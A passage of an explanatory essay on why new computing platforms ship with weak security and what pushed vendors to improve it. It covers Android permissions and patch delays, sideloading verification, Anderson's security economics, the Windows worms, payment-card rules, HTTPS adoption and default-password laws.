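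The survey recruited people through advertisements inside apps, so it may have over-represented people who tap on advertisements. But the laboratory group was recruited differently, and the same share of them paid attention to permissions. A fifth of that group could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews. Google did not review apps at the time, so users' judgement was the main barrier to a bad app.

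The researchers also wrongly assumed that an app needed permission to see the user's photographs. After writing the survey, they discovered that any app could view or edit them without it.

### From installation to use

In 2015, Android 6 began asking for some permissions when an app first needed them, as the iPhone already did. A user could now deny a game access to her location and still play it, and she could change her mind later. Requests made at the moment of use are also easier to judge than a long list shown before installation, because the context hints at their purpose, as when a map app asks for her location.

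Acar, Backes and colleagues criticized permission prompts in *SoK* (2016), a review of research on Android security. They cited an experiment in which most requests for private data came when the user was not using the app, or even the phone. The prompt appeared only the first time, so a user who agreed while looking at a map also allowed later requests in the background. The researchers recommended that future systems remove permission prompts entirely, because people ignore them as they ignore other computer warnings.

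Neither company did so, but both have since narrowed the access that a user's approval gives. Users can let an app use their location just once, and newer versions of both systems let an app open a photo picker, which gives the app only the picture the user chooses. As with the request to the phone's camera app, the user grants access through an ordinary action, with no warning to read.

### The encryption that apps switched off

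An app that connects to a bank should check the server's certificate, as a browser does. Otherwise, someone running a Wi-Fi hotspot can pose as the bank and read everything the app sends. Android's standard code did this check correctly, but developers could replace it with their own. A developer testing an app on a server without a proper certificate would see the connection fail, copy code from the internet that accepted any certificate, and leave it in the finished app.

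In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Sascha Fahl and colleagues examined 13,500 popular free apps and found that 1,074 of them, about 8 percent, contained code that could accept a false certificate. Jon Oberheide, another Android specialist, objected in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations* that such code may never run. Many developers, for instance, switch off the certificate check only while testing.

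The objection applies to the 8 percent, but the researchers also attacked 100 of the apps by hand. They succeeded against 41 and captured login details for banks, payment services and email accounts. Testing by hand can also miss flaws. In *Experimenting with SSL Vulnerabilities in Android Apps* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015), researchers repeated this kind of work and found nine apps with real weaknesses that their live tests had not triggered. In seven of them, the weakness came from one crash-reporting library that many developers had added to their apps.

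SQL injection had spread in much the same way, through thousands of developers who each made the same mistake. Acar and colleagues counted about 460,000 accounts with published apps in Google's store, and describe many inexperienced developers who struggled to get an app working at all. For other kinds of encryption, Android's defaults were unsafe, and a study they cite found at least one mistake in 88 percent of the apps it examined. The stores could have searched for these errors before accepting an app, but according to the review, Google's checks were not thorough enough to find them. Stores also have a reason not to be strict, because they earn money from having many apps.

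### One flaw, many phone makers

In July 2015 Joshua Drake of the security firm Zimperium announced a group of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video. An attacker who knew a victim's phone number could send a video message that caused a buffer overflow. On many phones the messaging app processed the video on arrival, so the victim did not have to open it. App isolation offered limited protection because the faulty code belonged to Android itself and had more privileges than an ordinary app. Zimperium estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable.

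Drake had reported the first flaws in April, with suggested patches, and Google had accepted them within days. Phones still lacked the patches in July because a fix had to go through several companies:

1. Google corrected the version of Android that it shared with phone makers.
2. Each maker adapted the correction to its own modified version, often separately for each model.
3. In many countries, mobile networks tested the update before they let it through.
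4. The phone downloaded the update, and the owner agreed to install it.

Any of these companies could stop a system update, and Acar and colleagues report that many phones never received one. Google could update the apps on the same phones within days through its store. Apple made both the iPhone and its software and sent updates straight to customers, so the iPhone largely avoided the problem.

In August 2015 Google promised monthly security updates for its Nexus phones and began publishing a monthly bulletin of flaws. Samsung and LG also announced monthly updates. That same month, another firm showed that one of the Stagefright patches did not work, and Google had to issue it again. The feared mass attack did not come, and in 2017 Google reported that it knew of no confirmed attack on a user through Stagefright. Memory randomisation had made the flaws harder to exploit on newer phones.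 The lack of a mass attack is a reason to be careful about predicting harm from a flaw, but it does not excuse leaving hundreds of millions of phones unpatched.

In *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (2015), Daniel Thomas and colleagues at Cambridge measured how common the delay was, using data from 20,400 phones whose owners had installed a research app. On average, 87 percent of the phones were exposed to at least one of 11 critical vulnerabilities. (Acar and colleagues give this as "at least 11" vulnerabilities per phone, apparently by mistake.) The Cambridge researchers also scored each maker out of ten:

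```
score = 4f + 3u + 3 × 2 / (1 + e^m)
```

Here f is the share of the maker's phones free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version of Android that the maker has shipped, and m is the average number of flaws the maker has not yet fixed on any phone. A maker with no such flaws gets the full three points for the last term, and one with a single flaw gets about 1.6. Google's Nexus phones came first with 5.2, and Samsung scored 2.7. Buyers had no other easy way to tell which makers kept their phones secure.

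In 2018 the German firm Security Research Labs tested the software of about 1,200 phones and found that some makers had advanced the patch date shown to users without including all the patches from the monthly bulletins. Google meanwhile reorganised Android so that makers could update it without redoing their own changes, and since 2019 it has delivered fixes for some system components directly to phones. Acar and colleagues had called for modular updates of this kind. Google and Samsung now promise seven years of updates for their leading phones, though many cheaper phones get far fewer.

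By comparison with the web and the PC, phones prevented some old problems and moved others:

| Old problem | What phones changed | Where trouble remained |
|---|---|---|
| Any program can read all the user's files | Each app can open only its own files by default | Apps collected data through permissions that users granted without reading |
| Users install programs from anywhere | Most apps come from one store, which can remove them | Fake copies of popular apps, and apps from outside the store |
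| Old versions of programs stay in use | The store updates apps automatically | Updates to Android itself, which depended on phone makers |
| Developers must add protection themselves | The system supplies a correct certificate check | Developers replaced the check with faulty code |
| Memory errors let attackers run code | Isolation limits the damage from a faulty app | Errors in the system's own code, as in Stagefright |

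Acar and colleagues call Android a story of "both victory and defeat" and consider central distribution its clearest success. They add that a central store could also use its power to withhold apps or updates from users.

### The price of a gatekeeper

Most iPhone owners could install apps only from Apple's store, so Apple could keep an app off their phones for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Since 2024, a competition law has required Apple to allow other stores in the European Union.

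Android always let people install apps from outside the official store, which is called sideloading. Its signatures proved that an update came from the same developer as the original app, but did not identify that developer. Anyone could take a popular app apart, change it and sign the result with a new key. Most of the altered copies researchers found diverted the original author's advertising income, though some contained malware.

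In August 2025 Google announced that Android developers would have to prove their identity even if they never used its store. It wanted a legal name, address, email and phone number, and in some cases a government document (Jacobs, *Android won't kill sideloading after all*, 2025). Google's main evidence is an internal analysis that found malware over 90 times more common among sideloaded apps than in its store (Android Authority, *Android's new developer verification rollout begins, sideloading changes are next*, 2026). The comparison does not isolate the effect of anonymity, since Google also scans and reviews the apps in its store. Identity checks may deter repeat offenders but will not catch a criminal who uses somebody else's identity.

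Opponents make their case on the basis of what Google owes its customers. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, argues that people bought Android phones because Google promised an open platform, and that an update should not take this away after the sale. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reported 318,500 signatures on a petition. Google gave some ground in November 2025 by promising a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps:

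1. Open the developer options and choose the setting for apps from unverified developers.
2. Turn it on.
3. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure to change the setting.
4. Restart the phone.
5. Wait 24 hours.
6. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Fraudsters sometimes phone people and talk them through installing a harmful app. A warning is little use when the caller tells the victim to ignore it, but a one-day wait before installation gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone else. The wait addresses the 2012 findings on attention better than another list of permissions would.

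The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. They apply first to apps from seven stores listed in Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), including Google's own store and Samsung's. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 and will extend to every source of apps over several months. Students and hobbyists can share an app without an identity document, on up to 50 devices according to Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Google first set the limit at 20.

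Keep Android Open's claim that the change "irrevocably blocks" people from choosing their own software is too strong while the bypass exists. Its supporters' better objection, which Cybernews also reports, is that Google could restrict or remove the bypass without a new version of Android, because it is part of Google Play Services, which Google can update on its own. Google reports that registered apps already account for over 99 percent of installations. The rule will therefore inconvenience few people, but they include many who chose Android because it let them install what they liked.

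## Why do new platforms ship with weak security?

One answer is that the makers of new platforms usually lose more by releasing them late than by releasing them with weak security. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made this argument in 2001, and it helped to start the field of security economics.

### The race for a market

People often get more from a product when others use it too. When software companies began to believe that the PC would outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote programs for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. The extra programs attracted more buyers to the PC, which led companies to write even more programs for it, until the Mac had lost most of its markets.

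Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so companies competing on price can drive the price towards zero. In *Economics*, a chapter of a security textbook, Anderson (2020) gives the example of encyclopedias. The *Britannica* cost $1,600 for 32 volumes, Microsoft then sold Encarta for $49.95, and Wikipedia is free.

A company can escape this if leaving is expensive for its customers. Suppose a firm pays $150 for Microsoft Office for each of its 100 staff, and a free program would do the same job. Switching would save $15,000. The firm will switch if retraining the staff and converting the files would cost less than that. If it would cost more, Microsoft can raise the price.

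Platform markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so releasing early is very valuable. Suppose two companies each have an operating system ready in March. One releases it, and the other spends six months removing security flaws. By September the first system has a thousand programs and a million users. The second is safer but has no programs, so few buyers or developers will choose it.

Anderson used this to explain the so-called Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right ...". He thought it perfectly rational in many such markets, while cynics blamed Bill Gates's character. Rational here means profitable for the maker, which may still have owed its users something better.

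Besides moving quickly, a platform maker has to win over developers, and strict security makes their work harder. A game can write to any file on a system without protection, but on a strict one its developer must work out which files the game needs, ask for access to them, and deal with complaints when something goes wrong. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no such protection. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with an administrator's powers or needed services that were just as dangerous. Anderson (2012) wrote in *Security Economics* that Microsoft's engineers were not careless, since the company had to appeal to developers at least as much as to users to beat the Mac and OS/2, IBM's competing system.

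Platform makers racing each other tend to leave security work to users. Anderson gives the example of SSL, which left users to decide whether to trust a site's certificate. Criminals exploited their mistakes with fake sites. A competing scheme, SET, would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which was too expensive.

Once a company dominates its market, it can add more security, but it may choose protections that keep customers from leaving. Some printer makers put cryptographic checks in their toner cartridges, so that a printer with a competitor's cartridge would quietly drop from 1200 to 300 dots per inch. Anderson sees the same shift from weak protection to protection that serves the vendor in IBM's mainframes, telephone exchanges and Symbian, an early smartphone operating system. He chose these cases because they fit the pattern, and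 he did not count the platforms that launched with strong security.

### Why buyers don't reward better security

A maker might slow down if customers would pay more for a safer product. Anderson used an idea from the economist George Akerlof to explain why customers often won't.

Suppose a town has 200 used cars for sale. A hundred are good and worth $3,000 each, and a hundred are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers can't tell. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will pay the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are on offer. Buyers notice this, and the price falls to $1,000. Nobody sells a good car, even though some buyers would pay $3,000 for one if they could be sure it was good.

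A smaller share of lemons would not necessarily save the market. With 190 good cars and 10 lemons, the average car is worth $2,900, still less than a good car is worth to its owner. In practice, some owners need the money and will accept $2,900, so real markets seldom collapse completely. The loss depends on how many bad products there are and how eager sellers are to sell.

Suppose two companies sell accounting programs with the same features, but one pays for a thorough security review and charges $30 more. The programs look the same and both companies promise security, so most buyers choose the cheaper one. The careful company then drops the review from its next version. Anderson recalls that when the antivirus market took off in the 1990s, people bought the $10 product rather than the $20 one.

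Software buyers can be worse off than used-car buyers because the vendor may not know how secure its own product is, as Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics*. The vendor then has nothing reliable to tell buyers and less reason to invest in security.

The usual remedy is an independent test, but it matters who pays for it. The US government carried out the Orange Book evaluations itself and relied on the results. Under the later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor paid, so it could look for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none satisfactory. That is a small sample, and disputed cases are likely to be bad ones. But he also reports a study by Ben Edelman, which found that websites with privacy certificates were more likely to invade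 their visitors' privacy than those without.

Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his model there are two platforms, and people choose between them knowing how likely an attack on each is to fail. Attackers do best on a platform that is large and easy to break into, so they spread themselves until both platforms pay equally well:

```
s² × (1 − p) = (1 − s)² × (1 − q)
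```

Here s is the first platform's market share, p is the chance that an attack on it fails, and q is the same chance for the second platform. Taking square roots gives the ratio of the two shares:

```
s / (1 − s) = √((1 − q) / (1 − p))
```

If attacks succeed 50 percent of the time on one platform and 72 percent on another, the safer platform gets about 55 percent of the market. Better security wins customers, but each further improvement costs more.

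Arce's model fits poorly with the market that started the debate. In the model, both platforms survive only if the leader's share stays below about 59 percent, but by his own figures Windows had about 91 percent of PCs in 2016. His main disagreement with Anderson is that he assumes users know how secure each platform is, while Anderson assumes they don't. Some evidence favours Anderson. A 2012 study he cites found significantly poorer information security in US cities where hospital groups competed than in those where one had a monopoly. Patients can compare waiting times and buildings more easily than the protection of their records.

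### Who pays when security fails

A maker that must pay for its product's failures has a reason to take care, even if buyers can't judge the product beforehand. Cash machines are the best-known test of this.

Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer, denied making withdrawals that the bank had charged to her account. The bank replied that its systems could not be wrong. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes how the judge rejected this argument because it placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. American banks then had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. British bankers said that such a rule would lead to a huge number of false claims, but in the United States false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year.

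British banks told customers who complained about cash machine withdrawals that they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of a friend or relative. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) shows how this helped thieves. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank didn't believe her, and the theft came out only because the clerk confessed. Another bank printed full account numbers on its receipts. Two men watched customers type their PINs, picked up the discarded receipts and copied the numbers onto blank cards. A thief had used the same trick in New York several years earlier, but the British bank stopped printing the numbers only in mid-1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television.

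The banks' denials also kept them ignorant, because they had no central record of complaints that could show a pattern. In June 1992 a British minister said errors occurred in no more than two in three million transactions. As a group of customers pursued a court case, the figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000.

British banks spent some of their extra security money on special hardware to protect PINs, which most American banks just encrypted in software. Anderson concluded that the hardware was there to help the banks win arguments with customers. The economist Hal Varian later suggested to him that the broader pattern was a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

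The comparison has weaknesses. The customers suing the banks had hired Anderson as an expert, and he drew on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, victims' statements and published work. He did not compare fraud rates in the two countries. Liability was also not the only factor. Italy had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5 percent of cash machine turnover, and Anderson attributed this to fake machines and to real ones that worked offline, which let thieves use many copies of one card at once. Still, in the British cases, staff and managers ignored warnings, which would have cost their banks money under the American rule.

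Schneier (2009), in *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security*, proposed making banks liable so that they would fix their security. One reader objected that a clear liability rule matters more than who bears the losses, because if customers clearly bore them, banks would compete to offer safer accounts. This would work only if customers could tell which banks were safer, and they face the same difficulty as used-car buyers, who can't easily judge quality.

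Losses from insecure software often fall on people who neither sold nor bought it. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The websites lost business, while the owners of the computers and the makers of their software lost little. Varian remarked that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. According to Anderson and Moore, legal theorists have long held that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, which in this case was not the websites.

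### Other explanations

Failure to foresee attacks may explain some weak security, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. It is a plausible explanation for early JavaScript, because no one had let strangers' programs run beside a bank's page before, and Netscape added the same-origin policy within months. It is much less plausible for Windows 95, because Multics had kept users' files apart decades earlier. Cash machine designers did expect attacks, but they planned for criminals with the skills of a government spy agency, when the real thieves were copying numbers from receipts. If foresight were the main obstacle, weaknesses should disappear soon after someone publishes them, but SQL injection remained common for years after an article described both the attack and the remedy.

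Lack of training explains that case better. Many web developers had never heard of SQL injection, and Anderson blamed the banks' errors on a lack of expertise in his 1993 survey. But training depends partly on incentives, because a company that expects to pay for its flaws has a reason to teach its staff to avoid them. Anderson and Moore noted in their survey that software writers had better tools and training than ten years earlier and could write more secure software, but had little incentive to. A cleaner test would be to train the developers at some companies without changing their deadlines or liability, then count the flaws.

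A third possibility is that attackers ignore a platform until it is big enough to be worth their time. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to study why there was so little malware for the Mac. According to Engadget (2011), he assumed that antivirus programs stopped 80 percent of attacks on PCs and that no Mac users ran them. He also treated a captured Mac and a captured PC as equally valuable.

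Let m be the Mac's share of all computers. An attacker who targets Macs can reach all of them, and one who targets PCs can reach the 20 percent of attempts that get past the antivirus software. The two pay equally well when:

```
m = 0.2 × (1 − m)
```

This gives m = 1/6, or about 17 percent. Below that share, every rational attacker targets PCs, and Macs are safe however badly Apple builds them. The answer is sensitive to how good the antivirus software is:

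| Share of PC attacks that antivirus software stops | Mac share at which attackers switch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |

(Computerwoche quotes O'Donnell as putting the threshold at about 6 percent for a 90 percent detection rate, but the simple formula gives 9.)

Early evidence fitted the model well. In autumn 2010 the security firm Sophos was seeing one or two attacks a week on Macs and tens of thousands a day on Windows, according to Fortune (2011). That gap was far larger than the difference in market share, as one would expect if nearly all attackers chose the same target. Attackers also face switching costs. A specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* said there was no real market in tools for attacking Macs, so criminals had to build their own.

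Then in April 2012 a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. As ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) points out, Macs had only about 11 percent of the market, well below O'Donnell's threshold. The model could still fit if antivirus software stopped 88 percent of attacks, but a model that can be adjusted so easily is a poor guide to exact timing. The outbreak also had a more ordinary cause. Flashback used a flaw in Java, a system for running programs, that Apple had not fixed, although a fix for other versions of Java had been available since January. The general prediction that attacks would grow with the Mac's share has done better. Fortune (2015) reported that a security firm had found much more Mac malware that year than before, as Apple was gaining ground on its rivals.

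O'Donnell's model explains when attacks arrive, but not why the platform is weak when they do. A maker could build a secure system while it was small and nobody was attacking it, but Financial Cryptography (2010) argues that it makes economic sense to put off security until a real enemy appears, as Microsoft did in the 1990s. But the enemy may appear suddenly. Anderson found that in many countries organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and that losses rose dramatically once it took an interest.

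### The cases that don't fit

Phones are the hardest case for Anderson's argument, because Apple and Google both needed developers and still isolated their apps. Apple could perhaps be strict because it had already sold the iPhone for a year without outside apps and developers were eager to build for it. Google had no such advantage, since the first Android phone arrived after Apple's App Store. Anderson would expect a maker in that position to sacrifice security.

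Google made concessions to developers in Android's permission system. Users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions or not install it, which left the security work to them, much as SSL had. Isolating apps caused little disruption, because a new phone system has no old programs that would stop working.

A comparison of two Apple systems suggests that existing programs are an important reason for weak security. In 2012 Rik Farrow, the editor of *;login:*, judged that the iPhone's system had stronger security than the Mac's, with compulsory isolation and signed permissions for apps. Apple made both, so ignorance of the danger can't explain the difference. But the Mac had years of existing programs whose developers expected to use the owner's files freely. The gap remained in May 2021, when Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in court that the Mac had a level of malware "that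 we don't find acceptable", according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. He was defending Apple's refusal to allow other app stores on the iPhone, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

Control over apps also makes money for the store's owner, so the iPhone's security partly fits Anderson's view that makers favour protection that serves them. The original iPhone fits that view less well. Apple gave the phone's browser administrator powers even though it had no outside developers to please, so the need to attract developers cannot explain that choice. Pressure to release the phone quickly may explain it.

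## What made vendors raise their standards?

Vendors have mostly raised their security standards when weak security became more expensive for them because of damaging attacks, contracts, laws, or companies that control access to customers. Several of these pressures often acted at once, so the evidence that any one of them caused a change rests largely on timing.

### The Windows worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without their owners' help. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in 14 hours through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but the faulty component was switched on by default, and many owners did not know they were running a web server. In September another worm, Nimda, spread through email, shared folders and infected websites. The research firm Gartner advised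 companies hit by both worms to look at other web servers.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo, "Trustworthy computing", telling them that security now came before new features. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* credits the memo to Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", an email worm of 2000. These worms did come before the memo, but people inside the company were also pushing for change. Michael Howard, a security specialist, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates in December 2001 and gave him a copy of his book on secure programming. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he loved it. Another executive, Craig Mundie, was already thinking about a company-wide programme.

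Microsoft's customers had complained about security for years. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quotes an analyst who was surprised that the company was only now listening. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, described the Gates memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the company's leadership. Microsoft started all three in the year of the worms, after years of complaints, which is good evidence that the worms helped prompt the change.

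Another explanation is Anderson's theory that a company adds security once it has won its market. This may explain why Microsoft could be stricter with developers in 2002, but not why it waited until then, because Windows had dominated the PC market since the mid-1990s.

Microsoft planned to take 7,000 programmers off their normal work in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the *New York Times*. Gates told customers in July that the pause had lasted nearly twice as long as planned and had cost more than $100 million. This work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft made compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Designers had to list the ways an attacker might abuse a new feature before anyone wrote it. Programmers had to avoid certain error-prone functions and run tools that searched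 their code for known types of mistakes. Security staff then reviewed the product and could delay its release.

Outsiders wanted to see results first. The Register, a technology news site, printed the memo and said it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get one simple safety change in Microsoft's email program. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) pointed out that trustworthiness is harder to measure than progress on speed or features.

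A year later Gates sent customers a progress report, which CRN's *Gates Memo* reprinted. Two days after that, on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. It infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. A patch had been available for six months, but many administrators had not installed it, including some at Microsoft. Microsoft released patches at unpredictable times, and companies that tested each one before installing it easily fell behind. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on the second Tuesday of each month so that administrators could plan for them. Phone makers adopted monthly bulletins 12 years later.

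The most important change came after Blaster, a worm of August 2003 that infected millions of home and office PCs. Its author had hidden a message in the code telling "billy gates" to stop making money and fix his software. Blaster worked like this:

1. Every copy of Windows XP ran a service that accepted connections from other computers, whether or not the owner had any use for it.
2. An infected computer sent that service a message too long for its allotted space, and the overflow let the worm run commands.
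3. The worm copied itself across and began looking for more computers. The owner did not have to open or click on anything.

A firewall that blocks unsolicited incoming connections would have stopped the worm at first contact. Windows XP had included such a firewall since its release in 2001, but Microsoft had left it off by default because it could interfere with other programs. In August 2004, Microsoft turned it on by default in a free update, Service Pack 2.

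Microsoft's decision to turn on the Windows XP firewall by default in 2004 is the best evidence that attacks changed its behaviour. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, so ignorance can't explain the delay. By 2004, the harm from leaving it off had become more visible.

Microsoft paid to develop Windows XP Service Pack 2, a security update, and took engineers off the next version of Windows to do it. Its customers had already paid to clean up after worms. The update also stopped some programs from working, and IBM told its staff to hold off installing it.

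### The payment card standard

A shop that wants to take credit cards must sign a contract with a bank that processes the payments. That bank has a contract with Visa, Mastercard or another card company. Through these contracts, the card companies can set security rules for millions of businesses without legislation.

Card companies had a reason to demand better security from merchants by 2000, when a thief tried to extort money from the online music shop CD Universe and published thousands of its customers' card numbers after it refused to pay. Each card company first wrote its own rules. In December 2004 they agreed on one set, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It has 12 main requirements, including a firewall, encryption of card numbers sent over public networks, regular security tests, and a ban on keeping manufacturers' default passwords. Merchants also had to protect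 their websites against common flaws such as SQL injection.

Few merchants hurried to comply with the card-security rules. In December 2006 Visa announced that from the following autumn it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown it complied. It also set aside $20 million to reward banks whose merchants did. By January 2008 Visa was reporting that more than three-quarters of the largest US merchants had complied, up from a minority before the fines. The rules had been in place for two years without this effect, so it is reasonable to credit the fines and rewards for the increase.

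Pressure on merchants also reached software makers. Many tills stored the full contents of a payment card's magnetic strip, often without the shopkeeper's knowledge. The card companies published a standard for payment software in 2008 and then required merchants to use products that met it, so a maker whose till software kept the data would lose its customers.

It is harder to show that compliance prevented theft. Assessors found Heartland Payment Systems, a large payment processor, compliant in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach that exposed about 130 million cards. The attackers had first got in through SQL injection. Visa said that no breached company had been compliant at the time of its breach. That claim is nearly impossible to test, because investigators will usually find that a breached company broke some rule.

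Merchants bore most of the cost of the card companies' security rules. The National Retail Federation, their US trade body, complained in 2007 that retailers had spent more than $1 billion, and argued that it would be simpler not to make shops keep card numbers at all. The card companies had also designed a payment system in which anyone who learned a card's number could use it. Under Anderson and Moore's principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, the card companies would have paid more of the cost.

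### Encrypting the whole web

In 2010 many sites still encrypted only their login pages, so the browser sent the login cookie unencrypted with every later request. Specialists had known for years that anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy it.

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on. A user in a café could click a button to see the names and photographs of nearby people who were logged in to Facebook, Twitter and other sites, then double-click a name to open that person's account. Butler said he wanted to embarrass the sites into encrypting everything. People downloaded the program more than 100,000 times on the first day.

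Facebook offered full encryption as an option three months after Firesheep's release and made it the default for everyone in 2013. Twitter did the same on a similar timetable. Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, just after it disclosed a break-in, so Firesheep can't have started the trend. Firesheep also did little to change smaller sites, whose owners had less reason to fear bad publicity.

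Those site owners had practical reasons to wait. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the slow spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. A site needed a certificate, which usually cost money every year and took some skill to install. Many hosting companies had also sold HTTPS as a "premium" extra, according to Helme's *The encrypted web is coming*.

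Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, removed both obstacles. Its founders included Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, and companies such as Cisco and Akamai paid for it. A program on the web server gets a certificate without any human help:

1. The program asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for, say, a bakery's website.
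2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random piece of text.
3. The program puts the text at an agreed address on the bakery's site.
4. Let's Encrypt visits the address. If the text is there, whoever sent the request must control the site, and Let's Encrypt issues a certificate that lasts 90 days.
5. The program repeats the process before the certificate runs out.

A hosting company could now encrypt all its customers' sites at once, at almost no cost per site.

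Browser makers pressured websites to encrypt their pages by warning visitors when a page was unencrypted. Google's Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" in January 2017, and all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome were encrypted in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020. These figures count visits, so they depend heavily on large sites. Thompson, Savage and colleagues wrote in April 2018 that most of the pages people visited used HTTPS only because a minority of popular sites supported it.

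Much of the rise in HTTPS use came before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page, so the labels can't explain all of it. They may explain more than the dates suggest, because Google announced the plan in September 2016 and site owners had time to prepare. Free certificates, the labels and wider fear of surveillance after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures all arrived within five years, and the overall figures don't separate their effects.

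After 2020 the share of encrypted visits barely moved. Some of the remaining unencrypted visits were harmless or hard to fix, such as those to the settings page of a home router, which cannot easily get a certificate. Excluding such private addresses, 97 to 99 percent of visits were encrypted in 2025, depending on the operating system. But the Chrome engineers also found companies that had never addressed the problem. Many of them used an unencrypted address only to redirect visitors to an encrypted one, which happened too fast for anyone to see the label.

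In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. It asks on the first visit and again only if the user hasn't visited the site for two weeks. According to Google's early figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. Google could introduce the rule with so few interruptions because most sites already used encryption. In 2010 the same rule would have interrupted people on most of the web, and many would have changed browsers or learned to click through the warnings.

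The same power works for other rules. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* sets a deadline of 15 March 2027 for sites to replace certificates that depend on one older type of key. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that have not replaced them. Site owners have to do this work even though they have no contract with Google about it.

Sponsors of Let's Encrypt paid for the certificates, and site owners paid to move their pages to HTTPS. Certificate sellers and hosting companies lost some income.

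### Default passwords and device law

In autumn 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. It tried random internet addresses until a device answered, then tried about 60 factory-set combinations of name and password, such as "admin" for both. If one worked, Mirai installed itself on the device, which its operators could then control remotely. In October its operators, or people using their published code, flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites were hard to reach for much of a day.

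The Blaster worm and the Mirai botnet both did a lot of damage, but Mirai put much less pressure on manufacturers. Blaster hurt Microsoft's own customers, who knew Microsoft was to blame. Cameras infected with Mirai still worked, so their owners had no reason to complain, and the companies that suffered were not the manufacturers' customers. A Chinese maker of camera parts did recall some products, but the owners of many devices could not even change the password.

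Governments stepped in, slowly. Britain published a voluntary code of practice in 2018, and its first rule was to ban default passwords. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a standard in 2020. A California law on connected devices took effect that January. Britain's own law came into force on 29 April 2024 and requires makers of consumer devices to do three things:

- give each device its own password or let the user choose one
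- publish a contact address for people who find security flaws
- state the minimum period for which the device will get security updates.

Breaking the rules can cost a company £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law sets no minimum length for the update period, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short one. The law relies on buyers to notice this, but buyers have rarely favored products for security they can't see.

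The European Union went further in the Cyber Resilience Act, or *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), which covers almost all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Its preamble gives two reasons for the law: products have widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent updates, and users lack the information to choose safer ones. The second reason resembles Anderson's argument about used cars.

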